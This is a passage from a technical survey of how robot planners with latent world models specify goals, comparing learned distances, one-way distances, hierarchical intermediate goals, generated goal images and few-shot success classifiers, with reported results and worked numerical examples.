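Yu and Ye added this distance to a frozen LeWorldModel and compared scoring only the last one or two predicted states with averaging over the whole prediction.

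| Task | Embedding distance | Learned distance, last states | Learned distance, all states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 18.0% | 58.7% | 48.3% |
| Four rooms | 40.7% | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| Cube | 32.0% | 63.3% | 4.0% |
| Push-T | 40.0% | 51.3% | 42.0% |

Scoring the last states raised average success from 32.7% to 63.0%. More elaborate models that set intermediate goals averaged 49.8% to 61.7% on the same tasks. Success on the cube task was 4.0% with a summed cost, which shows that such a cost can still penalize necessary preparation, here the approach and the grasp, even when the distance is learned. The improvement to 63.3% on this task may not come entirely from the distance, because the planner also looked two model steps ahead instead of four.

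Jang and Ryoo, whose projection helped in TwoRoom, fit a matrix A that predicts the next embedding from the current one, z′ ≈ A z, instead of using the time between frames as a label. LeWorldModel's regularizer keeps the variance in every direction near 1, so any variance that A does not carry forward must be noise, with covariance I − A Aᵀ. If A shrinks a direction to 0.9 of its size, the predictable part has a variance of 0.81 and the noise has 0.19. For a direction that shrinks to 0.3, the noise variance is 0.91.

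In a U-shaped maze, keeping only the least noisy directions raised success from 42.0% to 96.7% with the longer planning horizon. On the cube task and Reacher, keeping them did no better than keeping random directions, and Push-T needed all 192 directions. The method also depends on how the encoder was trained, and success stayed at 52% with an encoder that had no such regularizer.

The adapter from Mylonas and Spyropoulos is a small network that modifies each patch embedding before the planner computes the distance, and it learns from the planner's attempts. At first it changes nothing, and the robot starts close to the goal, where the original distance already works. After each round of attempts, the adapter trains on pairs of images from successful runs, learning to give the later image in each pair a smaller distance to the goal. The robot then starts from a wider area, and the improved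 distance guides it through places where the original would have failed. The training program removes loops in which the robot returned to an earlier position. It also uses failed runs, ranking their images by how close they come to successful routes.

Most of the improvement in the two-room task came from goals in the other room, where success rose from 6 to 24 of 25 cases. The researchers then moved the wall and doorway without retraining the adapter. Given two positions, the adapted cost ranked the one with the shorter route first 85.8% of the time, compared with 71.9% for the original cost. They did not run the planner in the new layouts.

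This curriculum requires a signal to the training program when a run succeeds, and someone to start the robot from many positions around each goal. Two coordinates describe the ball in these tasks, but several objects on a table require many more, and the number of starting positions needed grows very quickly with the number of coordinates.

### Retraining the predictor

Chahe, Cai and Zhou (2026), in *Latent World Models with Monotone Planning Costs for Image-Goal Navigation*, kept a frozen DINOv2 encoder and changed how the predictor learns. Their robots drive to the place shown in a photograph. For each recorded drive, they add small, medium and large disturbances to the actions and calculate how far each disturbed path strays from the recorded one. Write cᵢ for the planning cost of path i and dᵢ for its average deviation in metres. For every pair in which path i strays farther than path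 j, the loss is:

loss = max( 0, mᵢⱼ + cⱼ − cᵢ ), with mᵢⱼ = max( 0.02, 0.5 · |dᵢ − dⱼ| )

Two nearly identical paths need only slightly different costs, while a path that goes badly wrong needs a much higher one. CEM relies on this ordering when it keeps the lowest-cost candidates. Since the loss could also distort the predictor's forecasts, training still penalizes ordinary prediction errors on the recorded drive.

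On held-out recordings, the planned headings differed from the recorded ones by 7.63° on average, compared with 20.27° for a DINO-WM planner with the same encoder. Most of the improvement came from a better predictor, trained on its own multi-step forecasts, which brought the error to 9.12° without the ranking loss. A contrastive loss, which pushes the outcomes of reordered actions away from the true outcome, raised the error to 13.80°. Chahe and colleagues point out that reordering a few similar movements often leads to almost the same place, so the contrastive loss separates outcomes that should stay close.

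### Retraining the encoder

Retraining the encoder offers more freedom, since it can change what the embedding contains. Nair, Savarese and Finn (2020), in *Goal-Aware Prediction*, began with the question of which prediction errors a planner can tolerate. Let c₁ be the true cost of the best plan and cᵢ the true cost of another. They prove that the planner will choose a plan within ε of the best if two conditions hold:

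error in the predicted cost of the best plan < ε

error in the predicted cost of plan i < (cᵢ − c₁) − ε, for every plan more than ε worse than the best

If the best plan costs 2 and ε is 1, the model's error can be as large as 7 for a plan that really costs 10, but must be less than 1 for a plan that really costs 4. Nair and colleagues added noise to the costs of 100 candidate plans in a simple navigation task. Noise on the best ten greatly reduced success, while noise on the worst ten had little effect.

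Their model therefore encodes the current image and the goal image together. The decoder reconstructs only the difference between them, so the embedding can omit anything that already matches the goal. If the task is to move a pen across a cluttered desk, the difference includes the pen but not the clutter. The difference also shrinks as the robot gets closer to the goal, which makes the most important predictions easier. This approach had lower errors on task-relevant states and outperformed a standard latent model. But because the difference is measured in pixels, it also includes a misplaced arm or shadow.

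*Supervise What Decides Success* requires the embedding to preserve the quantities that define success. On a simulated block-stacking task, the gripper had to end within 2 cm of its goal position, but a linear readout from LeWorldModel's embedding missed the gripper's position by 3.2 cm. The paper adds a linear readout of the gripper and object positions during training and penalizes its errors on both encoded and predicted embeddings. The planner does not use this readout and still compares whole embeddings.

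Training on the gripper position reduced the readout error to 0.14 cm. When all the quantities in the success criterion were used as targets, success rose by 5.05 percentage points on stacking, 3.5 on Push-T and 3.4 on the cube task, but did not improve on a coffee-machine task. These gains are reliable, with 2,000 trials per comparison, but small given how much the readout accuracy improved. The loss makes the positions easy to read out without controlling how much they contribute to the distance, which was also the problem in TwoRoom. Training with this loss also requires recordings that include the true object positions.

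Temporal straightening changes the shape of the embedding more directly. Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning*, compare each step in the embedding with the next:

vₜ = zₜ₊₁ − zₜ

loss = 1 − (cosine of the angle between vₜ and vₜ₊₁)

In the example of the cup on the shelf, the embeddings were (0, 0), (0, 3), (1, 3) and (1, 0), so the path made right angles at B and C. Each turn has a loss of 1. If the four embeddings lay in order on a straight line, the loss would be 0 and every push towards D would reduce the distance.

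Straightness also helps planners that follow the gradient of the cost. Gradient descent slows down when the problem's condition number, which compares the steepest and shallowest directions of the cost, is large. Suppose each action a moves the embedding z to z′ = A z + B a, where A differs from the identity matrix by at most ε, and ε ≤ ½. Wang and colleagues prove that the condition number of planning over K steps is then at most κ(B)² · e^(6εK). For five steps, the exponential factor is about 1.35 if ε is 0.01 and about 20 if ε is 0.1.

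In a U-shaped maze, straightening raised a gradient planner's success rate from 44% to 94% without replanning, and from 81% to 100% with it. Distances in the straightened embedding also followed the shortest routes around the walls, even though the training recordings did not take those routes. In another maze, touching the right wall moved the agent to the left side, and in one example the planner used this shortcut. Push-T goals 50 steps away remained hard. With replanning, straightening raised success from 29% to 33% for one encoder and lowered it from 27% to 24% for another.

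LeWorldModel's paths already straighten somewhat without this loss, but *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026) finds that adding it can still improve the model's plans, most clearly on the cube and TwoRoom tasks.

In *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models*, Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026) bring the embedding closer to what MBOLD learns. They train the encoder so that −‖E(s) − E(g)‖ approximates the value of being in scene s when the goal is g, with a penalty of 1 for every step before arrival. The training loss gives more weight to outcomes that were better than expected, so the estimate moves towards the quickest recorded routes rather than the average ones. When outcomes are random, a lucky run can make a risky route look short, a drawback similar to that of dynamical distances.

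### Distances that depend on direction

Pushing a cup off a table takes one action, but putting it back may take dozens. Euclidean distance cannot represent this difference, because it is the same in both directions. The cost functions in Yu and Ye, in Jang and Ryoo, and in Mylonas and Spyropoulos have the same limitation.

A quasimetric is a distance that can differ by direction. It is never negative, it is zero from a scene to itself, and going through an intermediate scene can never be shorter than the direct distance. The true minimum number of actions between scenes has these properties. Bai and Xiong (2026), in *Progress-JEPA*, build a one-way distance by adding a directed term to an ordinary one:

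d(z, g) = ‖p(z) − p(g)‖ + maximum over k of max( 0, qₖ(z) − qₖ(g) )

Here p and q are lists of numbers that small networks compute from the embeddings. Suppose the ordinary part of the distance between "cup on the table" and "cup on the floor" is 3, and q contains one number, 0 for the table and 50 for the floor. The distance is then 3 + 0 = 3 from table to floor and 3 + 50 = 53 from floor to table.

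The formula allows such a difference, but d has to learn it from the recordings. Bai and Xiong train d to match the number of steps from an earlier image to a later one in the same demonstration. This number is an upper bound on the length of the shortest route, and it is exact only if the demonstrator took that route. They also push images from different demonstrations apart so that unfamiliar pairs don't get very low distances by accident, though this will sometimes separate scenes that are actually close. They train the encoder and predictor together with the distance.

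On Push-T demonstrations, the new distance had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the number of steps between images, compared with 0.65 for LeWorldModel's embedding distance. But for Push-T and the cube task, Bai and Xiong plan with ordinary Euclidean distance in the retrained embedding, which raised success on the cube task by 14.2 points. They use the one-way distance for navigation and reaching, and it raised success in TwoRoom from 97.4% to 100%. Apparently, a cost can order the frames of a good demonstration almost perfectly and still not be the best cost for a planner, which also has to compare many bad attempts.

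Destrade and colleagues compared ordinary and one-way distances more directly. They trained on random movements and tested on rooms divided by a wall and on mazes not used in training.

| How the encoder learned | Wall, small steps | Wall, large steps | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next embedding | 55% | 89% | 54% |
| Value of each scene, Euclidean distance | 63% | 94% | 49% |
| Value of each scene, one-way distance | 71% | 96% | 63% |

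The one-way version did best everywhere, and the Euclidean version did worse in the maze than ordinary prediction training. But Destrade and colleagues note that the one-way distance helped even where the true distance is the same in both directions. They think its more flexible form makes training easier. Jang and Ryoo also fitted the one-way distance of Bai and Xiong to a frozen LeWorldModel. Across six tasks, it did only one or two percentage points better on average than their own symmetric projection. These experiments are evidence that one-way distances are useful, but only weak evidence that direction itself caused the gains. None of them focuses on actions the robot cannot undo, such as spilling or breaking something.

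### Recordings and goal images still set the limits

Most of these distances come from recorded behaviour, so they reflect its habits and gaps. Q-learning can combine parts of different recordings, but it cannot learn a grasp that no recording contains. But the recordings don't have to start from every possible arrangement of objects. When Tian and colleagues confined the objects' starting positions to one sixteenth of the original area, success on the standard pushing task fell only from 55.2% to 54.5%.

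Distance estimates are least reliable for scenes unlike the training images. Hartikainen and colleagues therefore chose goals only from scenes the robot had already visited. A planner can't restrict itself that way, because it scores predicted scenes, and its search favors any that wrongly appear close to the goal. Tian and colleagues added a training term that lowers the Q values of randomly chosen actions relative to recorded ones. The term raised success on a door-sliding task from 41% to 58% but made no significant difference on the other tasks.

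Distant goals are difficult for a similar reason. As Destrade and colleagues point out, training samples cover distant pairs of scenes only sparsely, and discounting makes the differences in their Q-values tiny. With γ = 0.9, moving from 6 steps away to 5 raises Q by 0.059, while moving from 51 to 50 raises it by only 0.0005. An error in Q that is negligible near the goal can therefore hide all progress when the robot is far away. This is one reason to give the robot intermediate goals.

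All of these methods leave the goal image unchanged. In the mug and spoon example, even a perfect steps-to-goal distance counts the actions needed to put the spoon back. If the daylight has changed, no sequence of actions may reproduce the photograph, and the exact distance to it would be infinite. Learned distances are usually less strict, because the encoder or the training pairs reduce the weight of some details. Arm-matched pairs do this for the arm, but a person who only wanted the mug moved still can't specify that the spoon doesn't matter.

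## Setting intermediate goals when the direct route fails

Some tasks require a robot to make the scene look less like the goal image before the two can match. For example, if the image shows a cup on a shelf with the gripper around it, a gripper that starts near the shelf has to move away to fetch the cup and bring it back.

### Why the gripper stops over the target

In a made-up example, a robot has to move a cup from the 0 cm mark on a table to the 30 cm mark. The gripper starts at 20 cm, and the goal image shows it at 30 cm, holding the cup. The planner minimizes the sum of the gripper's and the cup's distances from their positions in the goal image. It plans 10 cm of movement ahead.

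1. The cost starts at 10 + 30 = 40.
2. Moving 10 cm towards the cup would raise it to 20 + 30 = 50, while moving 10 cm towards the target lowers it to 0 + 30 = 30. The planner chooses the target.
3. The robot moves there, takes a new picture and plans again. Any movement within reach now raises the cost, so the cheapest plan is to stay.

The empty gripper therefore hovers over the target. Replanning doesn't help, because each new plan starts from the same place. Fetching the cup would bring the cost to 0, but it takes 60 cm of movement, six times the distance covered by the planning horizon. A longer horizon could include that route, but prediction errors would accumulate along it, and few randomly sampled action sequences would contain a reach, a grasp and a return in the right order. A distance function that accurately measured the number of steps to the goal would also solve the problem,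 since an empty gripper over the target is still many actions from success.

### Planning at two time scales

The planner in *V-JEPA 2* avoided this problem because a person supplied the intermediate images. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) introduces HWM, a method that generates intermediate goals itself. It uses two predictive models that share one encoder. The lower model, F₁, predicts the effect of single actions, while the upper model, F₂, predicts the effect of macro-actions, each of which summarises a stretch of movement in four numbers. A third network learns to compress recorded actions into macro-actions. For the real arm, the upper model trained on recorded segments of up to four seconds, predicting the embedding at a random intermediate point and then at the end.

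If z is the current embedding and z_g the goal embedding, each round of planning has three steps:

upper search: minimise ‖ F₂(l₁, l₂; z) − z_g ‖₁ over macro-actions l₁ and l₂

intermediate goal: z̃ = F₂(l₁; z), using the best l₁

lower search: minimise ‖ F₁(a₁, a₂; z) − z̃ ‖₁ over actions a₁ and a₂

In the cup example, l₁ could take the gripper to the cup and l₂ could bring both to the target. The upper search scores only the end of l₂, so it doesn't penalize the detour. The lower search then tries to match an embedding of the gripper at the cup, so moving towards the cup improves its score. Because the two models share an encoder, the lower planner can use the upper model's prediction as its goal without converting it into an image. The robot executes one action, then both levels plan again.

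The real-robot tests of HWM used an arm with a cup and a box. Each object had ten pairs of start and goal scenes, with five trials per pair. The goal was one final picture and the gripper's final pose. The single-level planner used the same architecture and training data as HWM's lower level.

| Planner | Intermediate goal | Cup | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-level | None | 0% | 0% |
| HWM | Predicted by the upper level | 70% | 60% |
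| Single-level | Photograph of the grasp, made by a person | 80% | 80% |
| HWM | Photograph of the grasp, made by a person | 80% | 80% |

The single-level planner reached 80% success when given a photograph of the grasp, so its predictor and embedding distance were good enough for each half of the task. Without the photograph, it lacked only an intermediate goal. HWM supplied one automatically and achieved most of the same improvement.

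The 95% confidence interval for the cup result is 55% to 82%, but this probably understates the uncertainty. Repeated trials of the same pair nearly always ended the same way, so the evidence is closer to ten independent cases than to fifty. Even so, eight of the ten pairs succeeded at least once with each object, and the other two failed every time with both, while the single-level planner never succeeded. The remaining failures came mainly from misjudged depth and near misses.

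Intermediate goals also help when the main difficulty is distance. On simulated Push-T, HWM raised success from 84% to 89% for goals 25 steps away and from 17% to 61% for goals 75 steps away. A single-level model with slightly more parameters than HWM reached only 15% at the longer distance, so size alone does not explain the improvement. Better long-range prediction may explain part of it. On recordings of real robot arms, a single upper-level prediction was more accurate than a chain of lower-level predictions beyond 1.5 seconds, but less accurate up to about one second.

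### Searching for intermediate goals

The idea predates embedding planners. Nair and Finn (2019), in *Hierarchical Foresight*, consider a robot that has to open a drawer and put a book in it. The final image gives almost no guidance until the last stage. Their method, Hierarchical Visual Foresight, searches for K intermediate images s₁, …, s_K that make the hardest stage as easy as possible:

minimise the largest of C_plan(start, s₁), C_plan(s₁, s₂), …, C_plan(s_K, goal)

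C_plan is the pixel cost that an ordinary visual planner predicts it will reach when planning from one image to the next. Minimising the sum of these costs would not necessarily divide the task evenly. If the total is 10 wherever the route is split, the sum is the same for a split into 1 and 9 as for one into 5 and 5, whereas minimising the largest cost selects the even split. The choice made little difference in a maze, where the two versions succeeded in 54% and 53% of trials.

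A generative network turns eight numbers into a plausible image of the scene, so the search is over those numbers instead of pixels. The cross-entropy method (CEM) draws 200 lists of intermediate images, plans every stage of each list inside the video model, and keeps the best 40. This is slow because each list requires several complete searches for actions.

In a simulated task of closing a door and pushing two blocks off a desk, the robot succeeded about 15% of the time with zero or one intermediate image, and over 42% of the time with two. But adding more images makes the search harder. In the maze, success fell with more than two images, and the method failed with five or more. For real robot data, Nair and Finn only inspected the proposed images and did not run the plans.

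An upper-level search can also exploit errors in its own model. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports this problem in a two-level version of LeWorldModel. With intermediate goals taken from real future observations, the lower planner reached 73.3% success on Push-T goals 50 steps away. The paper concludes that the main weakness was the quality of the upper search's goals. *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (2026) warns that an unconstrained search can favour unrealistic transitions, and adds a penalty to the upper-level cost. HWM limits each macro-action value to the middle 96% of its range in recent training data.

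Xiang and Liu (2026), in *Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models*, replace HWM's upper-level search with a small network trained on recorded trajectories. The network produces an input that the frozen upper model turns into an intermediate goal. This raised success rates by 19 to 36 percentage points on three simulated benchmarks and made no difference on a fourth. The gains suggest that recorded behaviour can be a better guide to intermediate goals than an open search.

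### Learning the next step from demonstrations

*FF-JEPA* (Masip, Swinnen and colleagues, 2026) removes the final image as well. Its subgoal predictor learns which embedding usually comes next from demonstrations of a task that don't include the actions. At each round, it predicts three future embeddings from the current embedding and a task label. A frozen world model then plans towards the nearest one.

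One version of the predictor outputs the average next embedding, while another samples a possible next embedding. The researchers compared both with planners that receive a goal image and with Diffusion Policy, a network trained to output actions using the same demonstrations with action labels. The Push-T column gives the share of the target area that the block covered, and the other columns give success rates.

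| Method | Push-T | Kitchen tasks | Four-legged robot in a basement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-level planner, goal image | 0.15 | 4.3% | 5.3% |
| HWM, goal image | 0.41 | 5.3% | 29.3% |
| FF-JEPA, average | 0.82 | 89.0% | 82.0% |
| FF-JEPA, samples | 0.76 | 82.5% | 90.7% |
| Diffusion Policy | 0.86 | 94.5% | 65.2% |

The gap between FF-JEPA and HWM is large, but FF-JEPA had demonstrations of the test tasks, while HWM had only a goal image. The kitchen tests also used different starting scenes for the two methods. All the experiments were simulated, and the task labels came from fixed sets of ten and twenty instructions. FF-JEPA is therefore useful for a known list of tasks, whereas HWM can accept a new goal image without a demonstration.

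The embedding distance can also be less accurate overall when intermediate goals are close. On Push-T, the encoder with the best results had a rank correlation of only 0.33 between distance to the final image and steps remaining. Another encoder had a correlation of 0.80 but covered less of the target (0.71 against 0.82). Masip and colleagues suggest that the subgoal predictor provides the long-range direction, so the distance has to be right only near the next goal. The encoder with the better coverage also recorded the block's orientation more accurately.

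### Generating a goal image from an instruction

Someone who asks a robot to put a cup on the shelf usually has no photograph of the cup there. An image generator can edit the current camera image to show the requested result.

*Goal-VLA* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses one general model to add detail to the instruction and another to draw the goal image. The system cuts the target object out of the generated image and lays it, partly transparent, over the real scene. A checking model then compares the result with the instruction. If it finds a mistake, it rewrites the prompt and the system tries again. From the accepted image, the system calculates how the object must move and turn in three dimensions, and passes that movement to a conventional motion planner. The goal therefore doesn't include the arm's appearance or the background. A secondary summary on besthub.dev gives a success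 rate of 88.8% with up to three rounds of checking.

To produce a goal image, *Envision* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identifies the region that contains the object and focuses the edit there, because general image editors often alter other parts of the scene. A video model then fills in the frames between the current picture and the goal image, and Diffusion Policy turns those frames into actions. Success ranged from 34% to 100% across six simulated tasks, compared with 0% to 91% for a system that predicted video forwards without a goal image. Gu and colleagues assess the goal images by comparing them with recorded final frames, which is possible only when the true outcome is already known.

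*Scaling World Model for Hierarchical Manipulation Policies* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes VISTA, which produces a sequence of short instructions, each with its own goal image. A learned policy follows them one at a time. After training on two hours of robot data with five objects, the policy succeeded in 69% of trials in new scenes with 21 unfamiliar objects. A policy with the same structure that received only the original instruction succeeded in 14%. Each figure covers 189 real pick-and-place trials.

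The images helped more than dividing the task into steps. In a smaller test with unfamiliar targets, the success rate was 4% with the original instruction, 31% with written steps, and 67% with written steps and images. In familiar scenes, the images gave no advantage (93%, against 96% with the original instruction).

Only Goal-VLA passes its goal to a planner, and that planner uses geometry instead of predicted images. Envision and VISTA pass theirs to learned policies, as does *GIFT* (2026), which generates one goal image at the start and reuses it throughout the task. These results are therefore only indirect evidence that a generated image would work as the target of an embedding distance.

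Chatterjee, Shrirao and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Images Are Control Targets*, tested what makes a generated goal image useful by keeping two learned policies fixed and changing only the image generator. Across nine generators in a simulated environment, success had a rank correlation of about 0.9 with whether the image showed the right object and the right final state. Photorealism had little or no relation to success. This result may not carry over to a planner that compares whole embeddings, since unrealistic lighting or texture could add to the measured distance to the goal.

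SGE-Goal first marks where the object is and where it should end up, then draws the goal image. With one of the two policies, its images led to 73.1% success on single steps, almost the same as real goal images (73.6%), while the general editor Gemini 3 Pro Image reached 63.3%. When the system had to complete five steps in a row, using each generated image as the starting point for the next, success fell to 30.9% with SGE-Goal and 4.4% with Gemini. Some decline is unavoidable, because five independent steps with a 63.3% chance each would all succeed only about 10% of the time. Gemini's drop to 4.4% suggests that errors in the images also accumulated. In a second simulator, Gemini was slightly ahead, at 12.5% against 10.4%, a difference of two episodes out of 96.

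### When the intermediate goal is wrong

If the robot cannot reach an intermediate goal, the planner still returns the plan that comes closest, so the robot may stop nearby and make no further progress. Averaging demonstrations can produce such a goal. If half of them pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their average may lie inside the obstacle. In the basement task, the averaging version of FF-JEPA sometimes kept predicting the same goal while the robot was stuck against a wall. The sampling version generated different goals until one freed the robot.

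HWM had a related problem when its macro-actions contained too many numbers. The upper level then proposed goals that were on a valid route but required a detour to reach, so the lower planner got stuck just as it had without intermediate goals. Macro-actions with four numbers worked best on the real arm.

A goal image that shows the wrong object being moved is harder to detect, because the robot can match it exactly. If the image shows the milk moved instead of the cup, the planner's cost is low once the robot has moved the milk. Goal-VLA's checking step can catch some of these errors, but its generator and checker both come from Google's Gemini family and might misinterpret an instruction in the same way.

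The system can also move to the next stage too early. Suppose the intermediate image shows the gripper closed around the cup, and the next stage begins when the distance to that image falls below a threshold. A gripper that closes just short of the cup produces almost the same image, so the distance may still fall below the threshold. The robot then moves to the target without the cup. Nair and Finn use a pixel-cost threshold of this kind, and their method also moves on when it reaches a step limit, whether or not the stage succeeded. VISTA advances when the camera view matches the goal image. Qian and colleagues train its policy with goal images from slightly before or after the end of a stage, which makes it tolerate small timing errors, but they report that larger deviations can still cause failures.

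On the real arm, HWM needs no such threshold because both levels replan after every action. If the grasp fails, the next plan can send the gripper back to the cup, as long as the embedding distinguishes a full gripper from an empty one. Another option is to train a success classifier for each stage, so that the decision to move on doesn't depend on the same distance used to plan that stage.

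## Training a success classifier, and what it fixes

Pixel error, embedding distance and steps-to-goal distance all measure how far a predicted scene is from one particular picture. With a success classifier, the planner checks instead whether the scene counts as done. Write f(o) for the probability of success that the classifier outputs for an image o. The goal becomes the whole set of images that it accepts:

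goal set = all images o with f(o) > τ

Here τ is a threshold that someone has to choose.

Suppose the task is to put a fork to the right of a plate. A photograph of one success also fixes where the plate stands, how far the fork is from it and where the arm is. Any distance to that photograph therefore penalizes a correctly placed fork if the plate is 10 cm farther back. Measuring the distance to the nearest of several photographs helps only a little. If the plate can stand in 20 places, the fork can lie at 5 distances from it and the arm can have 20 poses, there are 2,000 acceptable scenes, and five photographs show only five of them. A classifier can accept all 2,000 if it has learned to respond to the fork's position relative to the plate.

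The fork example comes from *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning*, where Xie and colleagues list other goals that a single picture cannot express: putting an object inside a container, wherever the container is; arranging a rope into an approximate shape; and achieving either of two acceptable outcomes.

A classifier learns which details matter from its training images. The usual training loss is:

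loss = −log f(o) if o shows a success, and −log(1 − f(o)) if it does not

If the arm's pose varies at random in both the success and failure images, the network cannot use it to lower the loss. In the earlier mug and spoon example, the success images would have to show the spoon in many places. If the spoon always lies beside the mug in the success images and elsewhere in the failure images, the classifier may learn to require that position.

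Classifiers can also represent outcomes to avoid. *LS3* (2021), a planner that predicts embeddings, trains one classifier to recognise the goal and another to recognise states that violate a constraint. Someone who wants a cup on the shelf with nothing spilled could train the second classifier on images of spills. Classifiers work less well for exact placement, because they count every scene they accept as a success. If the success images show cups within 5 cm of a mark, moving the cup closer than that does little to improve the plan's score.

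### Learning a new goal from five pictures

Training a classifier from scratch takes many labelled images, including failures, for every new task. Xie and colleagues note that collecting failures is slow and would seem counter-intuitive to most users. Their method, few-shot learning of objectives (FLO), does most of the training in advance on other tasks.

1. For the table-top experiments, the researchers photographed random pairs of objects in many relative positions. Each task was one relation, such as the first object being to the left of the second. They labelled about 25 successes and 45 failures for each of 122 tasks. Some photographs served several tasks, so the whole set had 5,490 images. The arm had a random pose in each image, and about a third of the images also contained unrelated objects.
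2. The training program picks one of these tasks, adapts the network to a few of its success images, and tests the adapted network on other successes and failures from the same task. It then changes the network's starting weights so that the next adaptation works better.
3. For a new task, the user supplies five success images, and one adaptation step produces the classifier.

If θ stands for the starting weights and α for the size of the step, then:

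θ′ = θ − α · (gradient of the loss on the success images)

training goal: choose θ so that the network with weights θ′ has a low loss on the other images, over all tasks

An ordinary network adapted only to successes would learn to accept everything, because that brings the loss to zero. FLO avoids this by testing every adaptation on failures as well. It therefore favours starting weights for which adapting to five pictures of forks beside plates raises the score for that relation, but not for every picture of a table.

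The planner then needs a score for each predicted image. Xie and colleagues found that the raw probability worked reasonably well but was not always well calibrated, meaning that an output of 0.7 did not reliably correspond to a 70% chance of success. They therefore ignore all but confident predictions:

score = f(o) if f(o) > τ, and otherwise 0

Suppose a planner adds up the scores of ten predicted frames. A plan that leaves the fork in an ambiguous position might score 0.4 in every frame, for a total of 4. A plan that reaches the goal in the last three frames might score 0.95 in each of those and 0 before, for a total of 2.85. The planner would choose the ambiguous plan. A threshold of 0.8, which sets lower scores to zero, changes the totals to 0 and 2.85, so the planner chooses the plan that reaches the goal.

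A user can specify a longer task, such as setting a table, with several classifiers, one for each relation between objects. The user provides success images for each relation, and the robot works on one relation at a time, moving on when the current classifier detects success. Xie and colleagues used this method to bring three objects into a chosen arrangement. A false positive can still end a stage early, as can happen with intermediate goal images. The score also does not penalize the robot for disturbing the first relation while it works on the second.

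### Tests with planning and with reinforcement learning

Only one of the three experiments in the 2018 paper used visual planning. In that experiment, a real Sawyer arm had to arrange objects it had not seen in training, and the planner used the classifier to score frames from a video prediction model. The robot attempted 20 tasks with ten pairs of objects, and a task counted as complete if more than half of one object was in the correct position relative to the other. The robot also attempted tasks with unrelated objects on the table and tasks with two relations in sequence.

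Planning with the classifier succeeded substantially more often than planning with pixel error or an autoencoder's embedding distance, even though the planner could use the closest of the five success images for those two objectives. With the autoencoder distance, the planner moved the arm to match its pose in the example image and ignored the objects, as happens with pixel error.

Xie and colleagues also examined what caused each failure. They attributed a failure to the classifier if it accepted a final image that did not show success or rejected a correct plan, and to the planner if the plan looked successful in the predicted video but failed in reality. The planner and its predictions caused about half of the failures on single tasks. The researchers concluded that the planner could complete at least 85% of the tasks with a suitable objective, which implies that it completed roughly 70%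 with the learned classifier. The split is a rough estimate, because each half of the failures amounts to only about three tasks out of 20. The 85% figure also holds only if a perfect classifier would have prevented every failure attributed to the learned one. The most common failure occurred when unfamiliar objects lay on the table, and the researchers suggest training on a wider range of such objects.

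The other two experiments used model-free reinforcement learning, in which a robot improves a policy (a rule that outputs actions directly) by trial and error, without a predictive model. In the first, a simulated gripper had to bring a rope of pearls into the shape shown in five images. Because only the shape mattered, the training images showed ropes in five colours and at positions all over the table. To measure the error, the researchers aligned the centres of the actual rope and the goal rope, then averaged the distances between corresponding pearls. They also tried an "oracle" objective that used this measurement directly.

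In the second experiment, an agent in the simulated 3D environment VizDoom had to walk up to a particular object. The success images showed the object up close, and the failure images included views from farther away. A person judged each of the 45 trials, counting it as a success if the object came into the lower third of the agent's view.

| Reinforcement learning test | Pixel error | Autoencoder distance | Classifier | Oracle |
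|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rope, median error over 30 shapes (lower is better) | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Navigation, success rate | 33.0% | 44.0% | 77.8% | not tested |

On the rope task, the classifier closed about 70% of the gap between pixel error and the oracle. Its advantage over pixel error should be larger with real images, because the simulated images were clean and had an unchanging background, which favours pixel error. When the classifier led to a poor shape, the learning algorithm had usually raised the classifier's score, so it had found shapes that the classifier wrongly accepted. The navigation result is a weaker test of new goals, because the target objects had all appeared in training and only their combinations were new.

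All three experiments favour the classifier, but the evidence for planning comes from 20 tasks per setting with one robot arm. The rope and navigation results show that five images can define a useful objective, but not how well a classifier judges predicted images, since the learning algorithm scored images of scenes the agent had actually reached. *LS3* addresses the difference between predicted and real images by training its classifier on embeddings instead of images, because a predicted embedding may not correspond to any valid real image.

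### Which failures to collect

A classifier learns the boundary of the goal set mainly from failures that resemble successes. If every failure image shows the fork on the far side of the table, the classifier can tell successes from failures by checking only whether the fork is near the plate. It would then wrongly accept a fork to the left of the plate.

The rope and navigation experiments used success images from other tasks as failures for the current one. This provides many failure examples without extra labelling, and some of them will be close to successes. The table-top images worked similarly, since a fork to the left of a plate was a success for one task and could be a failure for another.

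For precise assembly, researchers deliberately collect near misses. Johannsmeier and Narang (2026), in *PAKT*, trained a robot to insert parts into electronic equipment, and their classifier's training data included images of parts that were only partly inserted, seated unevenly or touching the wrong slot. They collected about 1,500 success images and 3,000 failure images per task, which an operator labelled by holding down a button whenever the task was complete. Images recorded just before the press are automatically labelled as failures, which provides near misses. But if the operator presses late, some of those images show a finished task, and the classifier learns to reject it.

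*WoVR+* (2026) labels frames after they are recorded, marking every frame from the first success onward as positive and all others, including every frame of a failed attempt, as negative. This is quick, but it assumes that a finished task stays finished. If a phone slipped out of its box after the robot had packed it, the later frames would still be labeled positive.

Another option is to add the robot's own failures to the training data. *MURAL* (2021) trains its classifier on equal numbers of success examples and states that the current policy visits, mainly because a learning robot can find scenes that fool a fixed classifier.

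### Where to set the threshold

A low threshold rewards near misses, while a high one leaves real successes unrewarded. Xie and colleagues chose theirs by testing several values on tasks set aside for the purpose. Other systems use fixed thresholds. The example configuration in RLinf's *Real-World RL with Franka (Reward Model)*, a guide to training a robot arm, uses 0.8. Johannsmeier and Narang use 0.85, and *LAMP* (2026), a system for robot hands, uses 0.90.

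These numbers are hard to compare, because a classifier's output also depends on the proportion of successes in its training data. For an ideal classifier:

f / (1 − f) = L · (number of successes / number of failures)

A success classifier's output for an image depends partly on the mix of successes and failures in its training data. Suppose an image is 10 times as common among successes as among failures. A classifier trained on equal numbers of each gives it 10/11, or 0.91. With twice as many failures as successes, the output is 0.83, and with five times as many it is 0.67. Only the first classifier would accept the image at a threshold of 0.85. Some training programs cancel this effect by showing the network both groups equally often. *WoVR+*, for example, draws images from the rarer group more frequently. Because the mix can differ between systems, someone who copies a threshold from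 another system should check it against new images of successes and near misses.

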